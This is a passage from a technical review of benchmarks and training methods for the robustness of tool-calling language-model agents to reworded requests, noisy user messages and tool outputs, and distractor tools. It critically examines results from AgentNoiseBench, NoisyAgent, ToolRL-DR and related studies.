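Differences in grading probably explain most of the gap in the first column. Zhou and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change any place, person, number or date, which prevents most mismatches like "Miami, FL". Less than a sixth of their tasks come from BFCL, and some of the other benchmarks' graders ignore capitalization or accept any answer that contains the expected values.

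Their rewordings are also milder. In several API-Bank items, the rewriting model changed only one sentence near the end of a long dialogue, for example from "What day is it today?" to "What is the date today?" The indirect requests that the email assistants struggled with were a far bigger change, so an average over mild rewordings is little evidence of how models handle indirect ones.

The models and the difficulty of the tasks matter too. The models in the earlier study initially passed 90 to 98 percent of the tasks, so nearly every task could become a new failure. Models that start at 65 percent have already failed about a third of the tasks, and rewording can only turn those failures into successes. The two studies share no models, and o4-mini, the only commercial model among the 21 in AgentRobustBench, had the largest loss from rewording. If the other 20 had been similar to o4-mini,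 the average loss might have been higher.

For extra tools, the difference may come from how the researchers wrote them. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor added tools that served other, related requests, whereas Zhou and colleagues asked a model for tools closely related to an existing one. In a task to find the type of a gene mutation, they added four tools to the original two, including one that annotates mutations and another that predicts their effects. The closer a new tool is to the right one, the more often a model should confuse them, and the more likely the new tool could do the job.

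### Larger models

In the three families built on Qwen3 (Qwen3 itself, LoopTool and MUA-RL), the largest model did better than the smallest on the unaltered tasks but often lost just as many points when the tasks were changed. Altered information about tools lowered Qwen3's score by 40.9 points at 8 billion parameters, 46.4 at 14 billion and 36.6 at 32 billion. Runtime errors lowered it by 29.3, 25.0 and 37.7 points. LoopTool, a version of Qwen3 trained further on tool calls, lost 8 to 10 points more at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion from each of these changes. Rewording the requests lowered Qwen3's score by between half a point and 2 points at every size.

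Size still helped Qwen3 on the altered tasks overall, where it got 44.8 percent right at 8 billion parameters and about 53 percent at both 14 and 32 billion. Leading models are probably much larger than 32 billion parameters, so these results can't show whether further growth would help them. The questionable expected calls also limit how much any model's score could improve.

### Noise tuned against a strong agent

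*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) made a similar comparison with larger models and longer tasks. It used two benchmarks in which an agent deals with a simulated customer: τ²-bench, the successor to TauBench, and VitaBench, which covers services such as deliveries. It also used search questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, where only the tool outputs could be altered because there is no customer.

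They went through records of real conversations with agents and listed five common faults in users' messages ("user noise") and five in tool outputs ("tool noise"). A language model *G* then introduced the faults. Its system prompt *θ* told it how, and Wang and colleagues revised that prompt repeatedly to find the most damaging version:

*θ*\* = the *θ* that lowers the reference agent's score most on *G*(*x*; *θ*), provided the task can still be solved

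Here *x* is a user's message or a tool output, and the reference agent is a strong model such as o3. Every model was tested with the same *θ*\*, which makes comparisons between models fairer than HARDEN's separate searches did, but the results still overstate how often ordinary messages cause problems. The tuning doesn't seem to have made the noise especially hard for o3, which lost only 2 points to user noise on τ²-bench.

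The paper counts 24 models, though its main table has 25 rows because some models appear both with and without extended reasoning. Noise lowered scores by 20.8 percent on average, relative to where they started. These are some of the success rates on τ²-bench, averaged over four runs:

| Model | Released | No noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | December 2025 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
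| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | September 2025 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| o3, reasoning | April 2025 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average of all 25 rows | | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Tool noise lowered scores by about 22 points on average, and user noise by about 7. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often use general knowledge to make sense of a badly phrased message, but cannot reconstruct a fact that a tool failed to return.

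On VitaBench the two were much closer, at about 10 and 8 points, and GPT-5.2 fell from 0.53 to 0.45 with either kind of fault. Faults in tool outputs therefore don't always do far more damage than faults in requests. The difference depends on the tasks and on which faults the average includes.

#### Redundant details and contradictory instructions

Among the five user faults, repeating a detail leaves the correct tool call unchanged. But when a message is contradictory or ambiguous, like the request for one table on both Friday and Saturday, the model may need to ask a question instead of calling a tool. A drop in accuracy on such messages therefore doesn't show that a model is inconsistent.

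The retail tasks in τ²-bench allow a comparison of all ten faults. These are the average drops over the 17 rows with results for user noise and the 16 with results for tool noise:

| Fault | Where | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that test the limits of the service | User's message | 6 points |
| Redundant information | User's message | 8 points |
| Change of topic | User's message | 10 points |
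| Contradictory instructions | User's message | 14 points |
| Ambiguous instructions | User's message | 18 points |
| Redundant information | Tool output | 7 points |
| Misleading remarks | Tool output | 20 points |
| Wrong facts | Tool output | 24 points |
| Missing data | Tool output | 33 points |
| No valid response | Tool output | 40 points |

Redundant information did about as much harm in a user message as in a tool output. User noise and tool noise differed greatly in their effects because of faults that remove or falsify information, which none of the three ways of altering a request is meant to do.

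In one of the paper's examples of a cluttered tool output, a lookup of someone's baggage allowance also returned a user number, the time of the booking in two formats, a log number and a debugging message. Clutter of this sort lowered scores on HotpotQA by only about 2 points. It is much milder than the task-like text that Lee and colleagues added to TauBench.

The example of wrong facts is a less fair test. The tool reports three bags in first class when the booking is for one bag in economy, and nothing in its response looks wrong. An agent that relies on this response will misinform the customer. Unless a second lookup returns the correct booking, it's hard to see how any agent could do better, even though the noise was meant to keep every task solvable.

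The labels for user noise can also mislead. All the published examples start from a customer who asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. In the "redundant" version, the customer asks twice, which is closer to a wordy rewording than to an irrelevant detail. In the "inconsistent" version, the customer thinks the answer may be one or three and asks for confirmation, which is hedged information and doesn't change the correct lookup.

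These detailed results are only a rough guide. Nearly all the retail scores without noise are multiples of 1/112, which fits 28 tasks run four times each, so a drop of 8 points is about two tasks. The tables are also inconsistent. GPT-5.2's delivery score without noise is 51.0 percent in one and 62.1 percent in another, and on the airline tasks the results for redundant messages and redundant tool outputs are identical for every model but one. With redundant messages, 13 of 17 delivery scores rose, o3's by 17 points. Wang and colleagues describe contradiction as the most harmful user fault and ambiguity as fairly mild. Contradiction was the most harmful on the in-store tasks but not on the retail ones.

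#### When the noise arrives

Wang and colleagues also measured how uncertain the models were at each step, using 50 runs from six scenarios. Without noise, uncertainty fell as the task went on. User noise made models most uncertain at the first step, while they were working out what the customer wanted. With tool noise, uncertainty stayed high from the middle of the task to the end.

In a separate test, most models lost more accuracy from noise in the middle of a task than from noise at the start or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that by the middle, a model relies on the information it has gathered and treats a false detail as one more fact. If that is right, altering only the opening request tests agents when they are less likely to accept a false detail than they would be halfway through a conversation.

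### Reasoning before each step

Wang and colleagues report that models with extended reasoning were generally less robust than those without it. When they read the models' reasoning, they found cases where a model treated an irrelevant detail as a clue and based its reasoning on it. They attribute this to training data from which developers have removed such details.

The paper's main table supports only a weaker conclusion. It lists seven models both with and without reasoning, and these pairs are the best comparison because little else differs. On τ²-bench, user noise lowered these models' scores by an average of 7.1 points without reasoning and 7.9 points with it. Reasoning also raised their starting scores, so the relative loss was about 11 percent in both cases. Tool noise lowered scores by an average of 23.3 and 22.9 points, respectively.

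As a group, the reasoning models lost a smaller share of their score than the others on τ²-bench and VitaBench. They lost a larger share on the search questions (22 percent compared with 18), but those tests contain no altered requests. So reasoning made models better at the tasks but not noticeably better or worse at handling a flawed message.

### Unneeded tools in the toolset

A distractor tool works like a distractor detail, but it is in the toolset instead of the request. *ToolMATH* tests its effect using 7,699 mathematics questions and more than 12,000 tools, which are small programs that each perform one step of a solution. Each question comes with the tools needed to solve it, either alone or mixed with 5 to 50 others. These extra tools have five levels of similarity, from tools for a different branch of mathematics to tools whose descriptions share keywords with the needed ones.

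With five distractor tools from the same branch of mathematics, recent models barely changed:

| Model | Released | Needed tools only | With five distractor tools | Questions with a tool call, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 18.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | February 2026 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 59.6% | 60.6% | 75.6% |
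| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 57.9% | 55.3% | 86.2% |

The last column weakens the evidence for the first two models. GPT-5 used a tool on only one question in twenty, so the distractors could rarely mislead it. Even when every tool was a distractor, it got 99.0 percent right, because it could do the mathematics itself. Claude 4.6 is the better test of the recent models. On the questions where it called a tool, its accuracy was 97.9 percent with only the needed tools and 96.5 percent with distractors added. The questions in the two groups may differ, but there's no sign of a large loss.

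*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* prevents models from answering without calling tools. Its program, FuncBenchGen, generates tools with meaningless names, such as `func_yep`, and gives every quantity a random three-digit value. The model receives some starting values and must find a target value by working out which tool's output feeds which other tool. If the model passes a wrong value, the tool returns a wrong number and no error message, so the mistake can spread unnoticed through later calls.

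Each task contains up to 40 unneeded tools, or distractors, of two kinds. Disconnected distractors are unrelated to the solution, while connected ones accept a value that appears in it but don't help complete the task. For a restaurant booking, a currency converter would be disconnected, while a tool that takes the restaurant's name and returns its menu would be connected. All seven models, which date from 2025, did much worse with connected distractors than with disconnected ones. The type of a value therefore matters for distractor tools, as it does for distractor details in a request.

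Success rates also fell sharply as tasks required more calls. Averaged over all the toolsets, GPT-5 completed 72.5 percent of tasks that needed 5 calls, 38.2 percent of those with 10 and 15.0 percent of those with 20. GPT-4.1 completed 12.0, 2.2 and 0.2 percent. Models usually wrote valid calls but often passed on a wrong or outdated value. In one comparison, restating all the known values at each step raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5 to 81.3 percent, which suggests that it had failed more from losing track of values than from misunderstanding the tools.

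Real tools have informative names and often report errors, so these rates probably exaggerate the difficulty of ordinary work. But they show more clearly that a distractor tool can cause harm only if the model depends on its tools and the distractor accepts an input the model already has.

### Changes made together

Typing errors and misleading tools can occur together in real use. Zhou and colleagues tested one such combination on a 3-billion-parameter model. It scored 6.9 percent with the misleading tool alone, and the same when they also added typing errors to the request.

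The two problems could still compound despite this result, because the model had almost no accuracy left to lose. Its score also matches its result for one of the abbreviated-name changes, in which the expected call is doubtful. A test of combined changes needs changes that each leave most answers right, such as typing errors and the addition of a few related tools. Based on the averages for the 21 models, those two would together lower accuracy by about 16 points if their effects added up, and a larger drop would suggest an interaction.

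The tasks about cost and speed come closer to a useful combination, since they add a constraint to the request and a competing tool to the toolset. But Zhou and colleagues never made the two changes separately, so we don't know how much of the loss each one causes. Wang and colleagues report their ten faults one at a time and leave combinations to future work. Neither benchmark combines an argument constraint, a rewording and a distractor detail in one request.

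## Training and prompting models to withstand altered requests

The methods that make a test harder can also produce training data. A developer can have one language model rewrite thousands of requests and then train a tool-calling model on the results. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did this, but most tested the trained models only on ordinary benchmarks, so they offer little direct evidence of how well the models handle altered requests.

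### Training against a model that rewrites requests

In *Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, two models train against each other. One rewrites requests to make the other fail, and the other learns from the rewrites. The main experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each round has five steps:

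1. The rewriter, Qwen2.5-7B, receives a request and its expected call and writes a new version of the request.
2. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, acts as judge and answers the new request with its own tool call. If it picks a different tool from the expected one, the rewrite fails.
3. The judge then reasons about the remaining rewrites and rejects those that leave out an important value or no longer sound like a user.
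4. The tool-calling model answers the rewritten requests, and the rewriter learns from the outcome.
5. The tool-calling model trains on about 5,100 rewrites and the original requests. The next round starts with this improved model.

The rewards are opposed:

rewriter: +1 if the rewrite passes both filters and the tool-calling model's answer differs from the expected call, otherwise −1

tool-calling model: +1 if its answer matches the expected call, otherwise −1

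A rewriter trained this way tends to find one trick that works and repeat it. To keep the rewrites varied, the researchers added a small bonus for differences in meaning between them and stopped training once the average reward levelled off.

The first round used about 1,700 requests that people had annotated for real tools. The second added 300 requests that need several calls at once. The table shows BFCL accuracy in percent before training, after the first round and after the second. The last column gives the overall score after two rounds using rewrites from a language model not trained as an adversary.

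| Model | Overall | Non-live | Live | Irrelevance | Ordinary rewrites, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.3 → 39.1 → 44.2 | 56.7 → 53.6 → 69.1 | 53.9 → 59.5 → 61.8 | 90.4 → 69.8 → 75.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.8 → 38.7 → 49.9 | 78.0 → 41.5 → 80.4 | 55.9 → 66.6 → 69.2 | 55.6 → 72.6 → 71.7 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2 → 51.5 → 52.9 | 87.3 → 69.7 → 86.2 | 68.4 → 75.4 → 72.9 | 62.2 → 79.2 → 72.8 | 51.0 |
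| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 → 46.2 → 52.9 | 88.9 → 61.0 → 87.5 | 73.9 → 72.5 → 73.0 | 71.4 → 75.8 → 69.8 | 53.0 |

The two smallest models gained 5 and 6 points overall, the 4B model gained less than a point, and the 8B model lost nearly 3. Adversarial rewrites beat ordinary ones by 1.6 to 2.6 points for the three smaller models and made no difference for the largest. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

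Non-live accuracy collapsed after the first round and recovered after the second. The researchers suggest the models had not yet fully learned the new data. But the early training focused on requests that need a single call, and many non-live items need several, so the models may have stopped making more than one call. If so, much of the recovery came from the 300 added requests rather than the second round of adversarial rewriting. Ordinary rewrites produced a similar collapse and recovery in the 3B and 4B models.

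The training method also mattered. Supervised fine-tuning of all of Qwen3-0.6B's weights on the expected calls lowered its score to 34.9 percent.

All of these results are for standard BFCL requests. The researchers did not test whether the trained models handle new rewrites better, which was the method's purpose.

### When training rewards the wrong call

The judge's first filter compares only tool names. The researchers chose this because an argument can have several correct values and a stricter comparison would reject good rewrites. But every rewrite keeps the original expected call, so a rewrite that changes an argument can make that call wrong.

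The expected call for the rewrite about "two friends and I" still books for two, but the rewrite would pass the first filter because the judge calls the right tool. If the second filter also misses the change, the rewriter earns +1 when the tool-calling model correctly books for three. In the next step, the tool-calling model earns −1 for booking for three and +1 for booking for two.

Such a mistake does more harm in training than in a test, where it lowers a score. In training, the rewriter learns to produce more faulty items and the tool-calling model learns to miscount. The second filter may catch many of the faulty rewrites, but the paper gives no error rate for those that passed.

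When the tool-calling model is strong, faulty rewrites make up more of its apparent failures, as they do in a search for hard test items. The researchers give this as one reason the 8B model did not benefit, along with the rewriter's small size and a judge that was not strict enough.

As a partial remedy, the system could compare the arguments as well, and examine any mismatch more closely instead of rejecting it automatically. This would take little extra work, since the judge has already written a complete call by the time the first filter runs.

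### ToolRL-DR and mixed alterations

Zhou and colleagues, who built AgentRobustBench, also trained a model on altered data. They borrowed the idea from robotics, where developers train robots in simulators and vary conditions such as friction and lighting so that the robots can cope with the real world. Their method, ToolRL-DR, keeps an existing procedure for training Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning but replaces its 4,000 plain examples with altered ones, spread evenly over 16 of the benchmark's 22 kinds of change. They left out the other six, which are runtime errors, because a fixed set of examples cannot simulate a tool that fails during use.

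A second version kept about half of the plain examples. The table gives accuracy in percent and drops in percentage points.

| | Plain training data | Altered data | Half plain, half altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered tasks | 63.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| Accuracy on altered tasks | 40.4 | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| Drop from changed wording or spelling | 2.0 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Drop from extra or duplicate tools | 14.3 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
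| Drop from misleading information about tools | 45.0 | 33.1 | 36.4 |
| Drop from runtime errors | 31.5 | 23.1 | 23.2 |

Training on altered data raised accuracy on the altered tasks by 5.9 points without lowering it on the plain ones. Almost all of the gain was on tasks with misleading tool information or runtime errors. Changed wording had lowered the model's accuracy by only 2 points before this training, so there was little to recover, and the differences on reworded tasks are well within the margin of error. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether such training would help a model that loses 10 or 20 points when a request is indirect.

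The training method can matter more than the training data. On the altered tasks, the untrained 3B model scored 39.0 percent. It scored 26.7 percent after training to imitate the answers to plain examples, and 40.4 percent after reinforcement learning on plain examples. The 13.7-point gap between the two methods is more than twice the gain from altering the training data.

The improvement on runtime errors is surprising because the training data contained none. Zhou and colleagues think the model learned to be more persistent. The model's failures fell from 808 to 702, and the share of these in which it made no second call fell from 47.0 to 34.2 percent. It therefore gave up in about 140 fewer cases but made about 34 more wrong calls. Persistence is useful after a timeout, but the benchmark also rewards it after rejected credentials.

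### Adding noise to an agent's training

Longer tasks give a model more chances to recover from a confusing message. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, May 2026) presents NoisyAgent, a method that trains agents in simulated environments where users can be ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded, and tools can fail or return incomplete, misleading or cluttered results.

The agent attempts each task 64 times, and at most half of the attempts contain noise. Reinforcement learning favours attempts that do better than average. If all 64 shared one average, the noisy attempts would often fall below it just because they were harder, so the method compares each attempt only with others of the same kind, noisy or clean. Training starts without noise. When the success rate on noisy attempts comes within 5 points of the rate on clean ones, the system makes the noise more frequent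 and more severe.

Chen and colleagues tested the agents on customer-service and delivery tasks, with and without the flawed messages and tool outputs of AgentNoiseBench. These are success rates in percent, averaged here over the six groups of tasks:

| Model | Training | No noise | Noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3 | 14.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean attempts only | 28.6 | 22.1 | 6.5 |
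| Qwen3-8B | Clean and noisy | 29.9 | 25.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7 | 21.5 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean attempts only | 35.9 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean and noisy | 37.7 | 32.1 | 5.6 |

Training without noise raised scores on the noisy tasks by 6 to 7 points. Adding noise during training raised them by about 4 to 5 more, and raised scores on the clean tasks by a further 1 to 2 points. Training without noise therefore accounted for most of the improvement on the noisy tasks.

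Adding noise to every training attempt worked less well than adding none. On the noisy delivery tasks, the 8B model scored 11.8 percent without training, 16.0 percent after clean training and 13.3 percent after training with noise in every attempt. The full method, which mixes clean and noisy attempts and increases the noise during training, reached 21.5 percent. Keeping the noise at a fixed level gave 20.0 percent, so mixing in clean attempts mattered far more than increasing the noise.

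On noisy retail tasks, the trained 8B model also made fewer tool calls per conversation (11.4 instead of 13.9), and its replies to the customer were about twice as long. Chen and colleagues suggest that clearer replies reduced the need for further calls.

The results combine flawed messages with flawed tool outputs, so they don't show how much the agents improved at handling altered requests.

### Varied wording and argument values

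A simpler approach is to make training requests more varied from the start, without trying to cause failures. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, first published in January 2026, points out that generated training data often repeats a few common values. In one earlier dataset, most currency arguments are US dollars.

The method writes the tool call first and the request afterwards, which helps the two agree. A language model proposes several argument values or requests, a filter removes unsuitable ones, and the system keeps those that add the most variety to the collection. If *V*(*E*) is the variety of the existing collection *E*, the score of a new candidate *c* is

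gain(*c*) = *V*(*E* with *c* added) − *V*(*E*)

For requests, the system calculates this gain with several measures of vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning, and combines the resulting rankings. It then prompts the language model for more candidates, indicating which earlier ones did well.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,793 examples made this way, and trained two other copies on equally large samples from ToolACE and APIGen, two earlier collections of generated tool calls. On BFCL's non-live Python items, the model trained on the varied data scored 85.2 percent, compared with 77.8 for ToolACE and 77.1 for APIGen. But the APIGen model did slightly better on requests that need several calls to different tools (83.5 percent against 80.0), and both comparison models were better at recognizing requests that no tool fits.

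The study also compared its data with plain paraphrasing. A language model wrote four rephrasings of each ToolACE and APIGen request, and the researchers kept one at random. Paraphrasing made ToolACE slightly more varied and left APIGen unchanged or slightly worse. The new data did better on three of four measures that the method had not optimized, and paraphrased ToolACE did marginally better on the fourth.

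That comparison measures only how varied the text is. The researchers trained no model on the paraphrased requests, so nobody knows whether doing so would have given the same accuracy. The three training sets also differ in their tools and in how they choose the unneeded tools offered with each request, so some of the 7-point advantage may come from those differences rather than from wording.

#### TOUCAN and SUPERNOVA

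Two other projects used similar alterations as training data, with little benefit. *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 1.5 million records of tool use. One prompt used to build it moves a task to a new setting with a different kind of user, and another adds constraints but keeps the same target tools. The system then generates a new record of tool calls for each rewritten task, which avoids the outdated expected calls that could spoil adversarial training.

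Adding 15,800 of these rewritten examples to the training data changed Qwen2.5-14B's BFCL score from 64.7 to 64.6 percent. On TauBench, its score rose by half a point on airline tasks and 2 points on retail tasks. Neither benchmark alters its requests, so a gain in consistency could have gone unnoticed.

In *SUPERNOVA*, Suvarna, Phan and colleagues (2026) altered general reasoning questions instead of tool calls. They prompted a language model to insert a plausible distractor that reads naturally, change as little of the question as possible, and explain why the answer stays the same. They used the same prompt to add several kinds of difficulty, such as longer text or a misleading hint. Qwen3-0.6B trained on a mixture of original and altered questions solved 18.3 to 22.6 percent of a difficult test within eight tries, depending on the kind of change. Training on the original questions alone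 gave 22.8 percent.

The test was unaltered, and the model was tiny. The prompt is also meant to produce questions that a mid-tier model would fail, which may be too hard for such a small model to learn from.

### Remedies at run time

Developers who can't retrain a model can change how they prompt it. Shi and colleagues found that telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped with mathematics problems. Developers can also ask the model to restate the request before answering, a method that Rajasekhar Reddy Mekala and colleagues named EchoPrompt in 2023. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 by an average of 5 percent on numerical problems and 13 percent on reading comprehension when the model reasoned step by step without being shown examples.

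Restating a request before making a tool call could turn a hint about dinner at Luigi's into a clear request for a table. But like any rewording, the restatement can lose a value. If the model restates "two friends and I" as "a table for two", the party size is wrong before it starts writing the call. Keeping the original request in context gives the model a chance to correct the error. EchoPrompt also dates from before reasoning models, which often restate a problem without being asked, so adding an instruction to restate probably helps less today.

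#### Sampling and rejecting

Another remedy, a form of rejection sampling, is to generate several calls, reject any that fail a check, and carry out only one. In the NoisyAgent results, the trained Qwen3-32B completed 43.2 percent of the noisy retail tasks on an average attempt, but 65.8 percent at least once in four attempts. A perfect check could therefore add more than 22 percentage points.

Real checks are weaker. Suppose a model writes the right call 80 percent of the time, and a check accepts every right call but catches only half of the wrong ones. The first call to pass will be right about 89 percent of the time:

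0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50) ≈ 0.89

A program can catch a party size written as a word. It can also catch a booking that would run past 8.45 pm, provided someone has already extracted that limit from the request, but it can't tell whether the user wanted a table for two or three.

Where no check is available, the system can take a majority vote. If a model is right 70 percent of the time, a vote over five independent answers is right about 84 percent of the time. But if an unusual wording lowers the model's accuracy to 40 percent, and its wrong answers agree with each other, the vote is right only 32 percent of the time. Voting therefore reduces random variation but can make a consistent misunderstanding worse. For longer tasks, the system also needs a safe test environment, since repeated attempts at a task such as booking a table could otherwise make several real bookings.

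#### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to each possible token and choosing one. With constrained decoding, a separate program checks which tokens could still lead to a valid call and sets the probability of all the others to zero. The model then cannot add an argument that the schema doesn't define or write text where the schema requires a number.

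Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues tested this on code that sends requests to web services in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026). They used 395 tasks for Asana, Slack, Google Calendar and Google Sheets. A program translated each service's documentation into rules for a valid request. Illegal addresses and arguments disappeared. The number of correct requests rose by an average of 209 percent when the model wrote the whole request, and by 143 percent when it was given the address and wrote only the arguments. Such large relative gains were possible because the models had been getting most of the tasks wrong. Ordinary tool calls are simpler and come with a schema, so they would probably gain less.

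Giving the models the relevant documentation, without constrained decoding, more than doubled the number of entirely correct requests. When the models already had the address, the documentation lowered correctness by 3 percent because they filled in arguments the task did not need. An irrelevant detail can lead to the same mistake with an optional argument, and constrained decoding would allow it because the argument is legal.

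Constrained decoding also can't stop a booking for 8.45 pm when the party must leave by then, because the schema doesn't record what each user wants. If the user asks for the terrace, the rules force the model to choose "indoor" or "outdoor" but don't favour "outdoor". A developer could restrict the time to 7.15 pm or earlier for this one request, but someone would first have to work out that limit, which is the step the model got wrong.

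### Training on the test's own recipe

Many stress tests are released with the prompts that produced their variants. A developer can run those prompts on other requests to create as much similar training data as needed. A model trained on that data can learn patterns specific to the prompts instead of the skill the test was meant to measure. A search for copied questions would not detect this, because the training data contains no test items.

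Suppose a benchmark always adds its distractor as a second sentence about one of the user's relatives. A model trained on thousands of such requests may learn to ignore any sentence about a relative. It would do very well on the benchmark but still book for the wrong number of people when the irrelevant detail concerns a colleague or comes first. It might even ignore "My mother is coming too", which changes the party size.

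Eight of the 12 people who wrote the NoisyAgent paper also worked on AgentNoiseBench, and the training noise uses much the same categories as the test. The gain in noisy environments shows that agents can learn to handle these faults, but it is weaker evidence that they would handle different ones.

A fairer test leaves whole kinds of change out of training. Zhou and colleagues did this twice, once with runtime errors and once with misleading information about tools. In the second case, they trained a model only on changed wording and extra tools, and it scored 23.0 percent on misleading information, compared with 18.8 percent for a model trained on plain data. When a training set of the same size also included misleading information, accuracy reached 30.3 percent. Training on other kinds of change therefore added 4.2 points, while including the tested kind brought the gain to 11.5. Reporting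 only the larger gain would overstate how well the model handles kinds of change it wasn't trained on.

A developer could train a model on reworded requests and added constraints, and keep all requests with irrelevant details for testing. Different models, given different prompts, should write the training and test variants, because variants from the same model may share a style that the trained model can recognize. The test should also include extra details that matter, such as a mother coming to dinner, so that a model can't pass by ignoring everything after the first sentence. Once the test variants are public, other developers can train on them, and the benchmark will need new ones.
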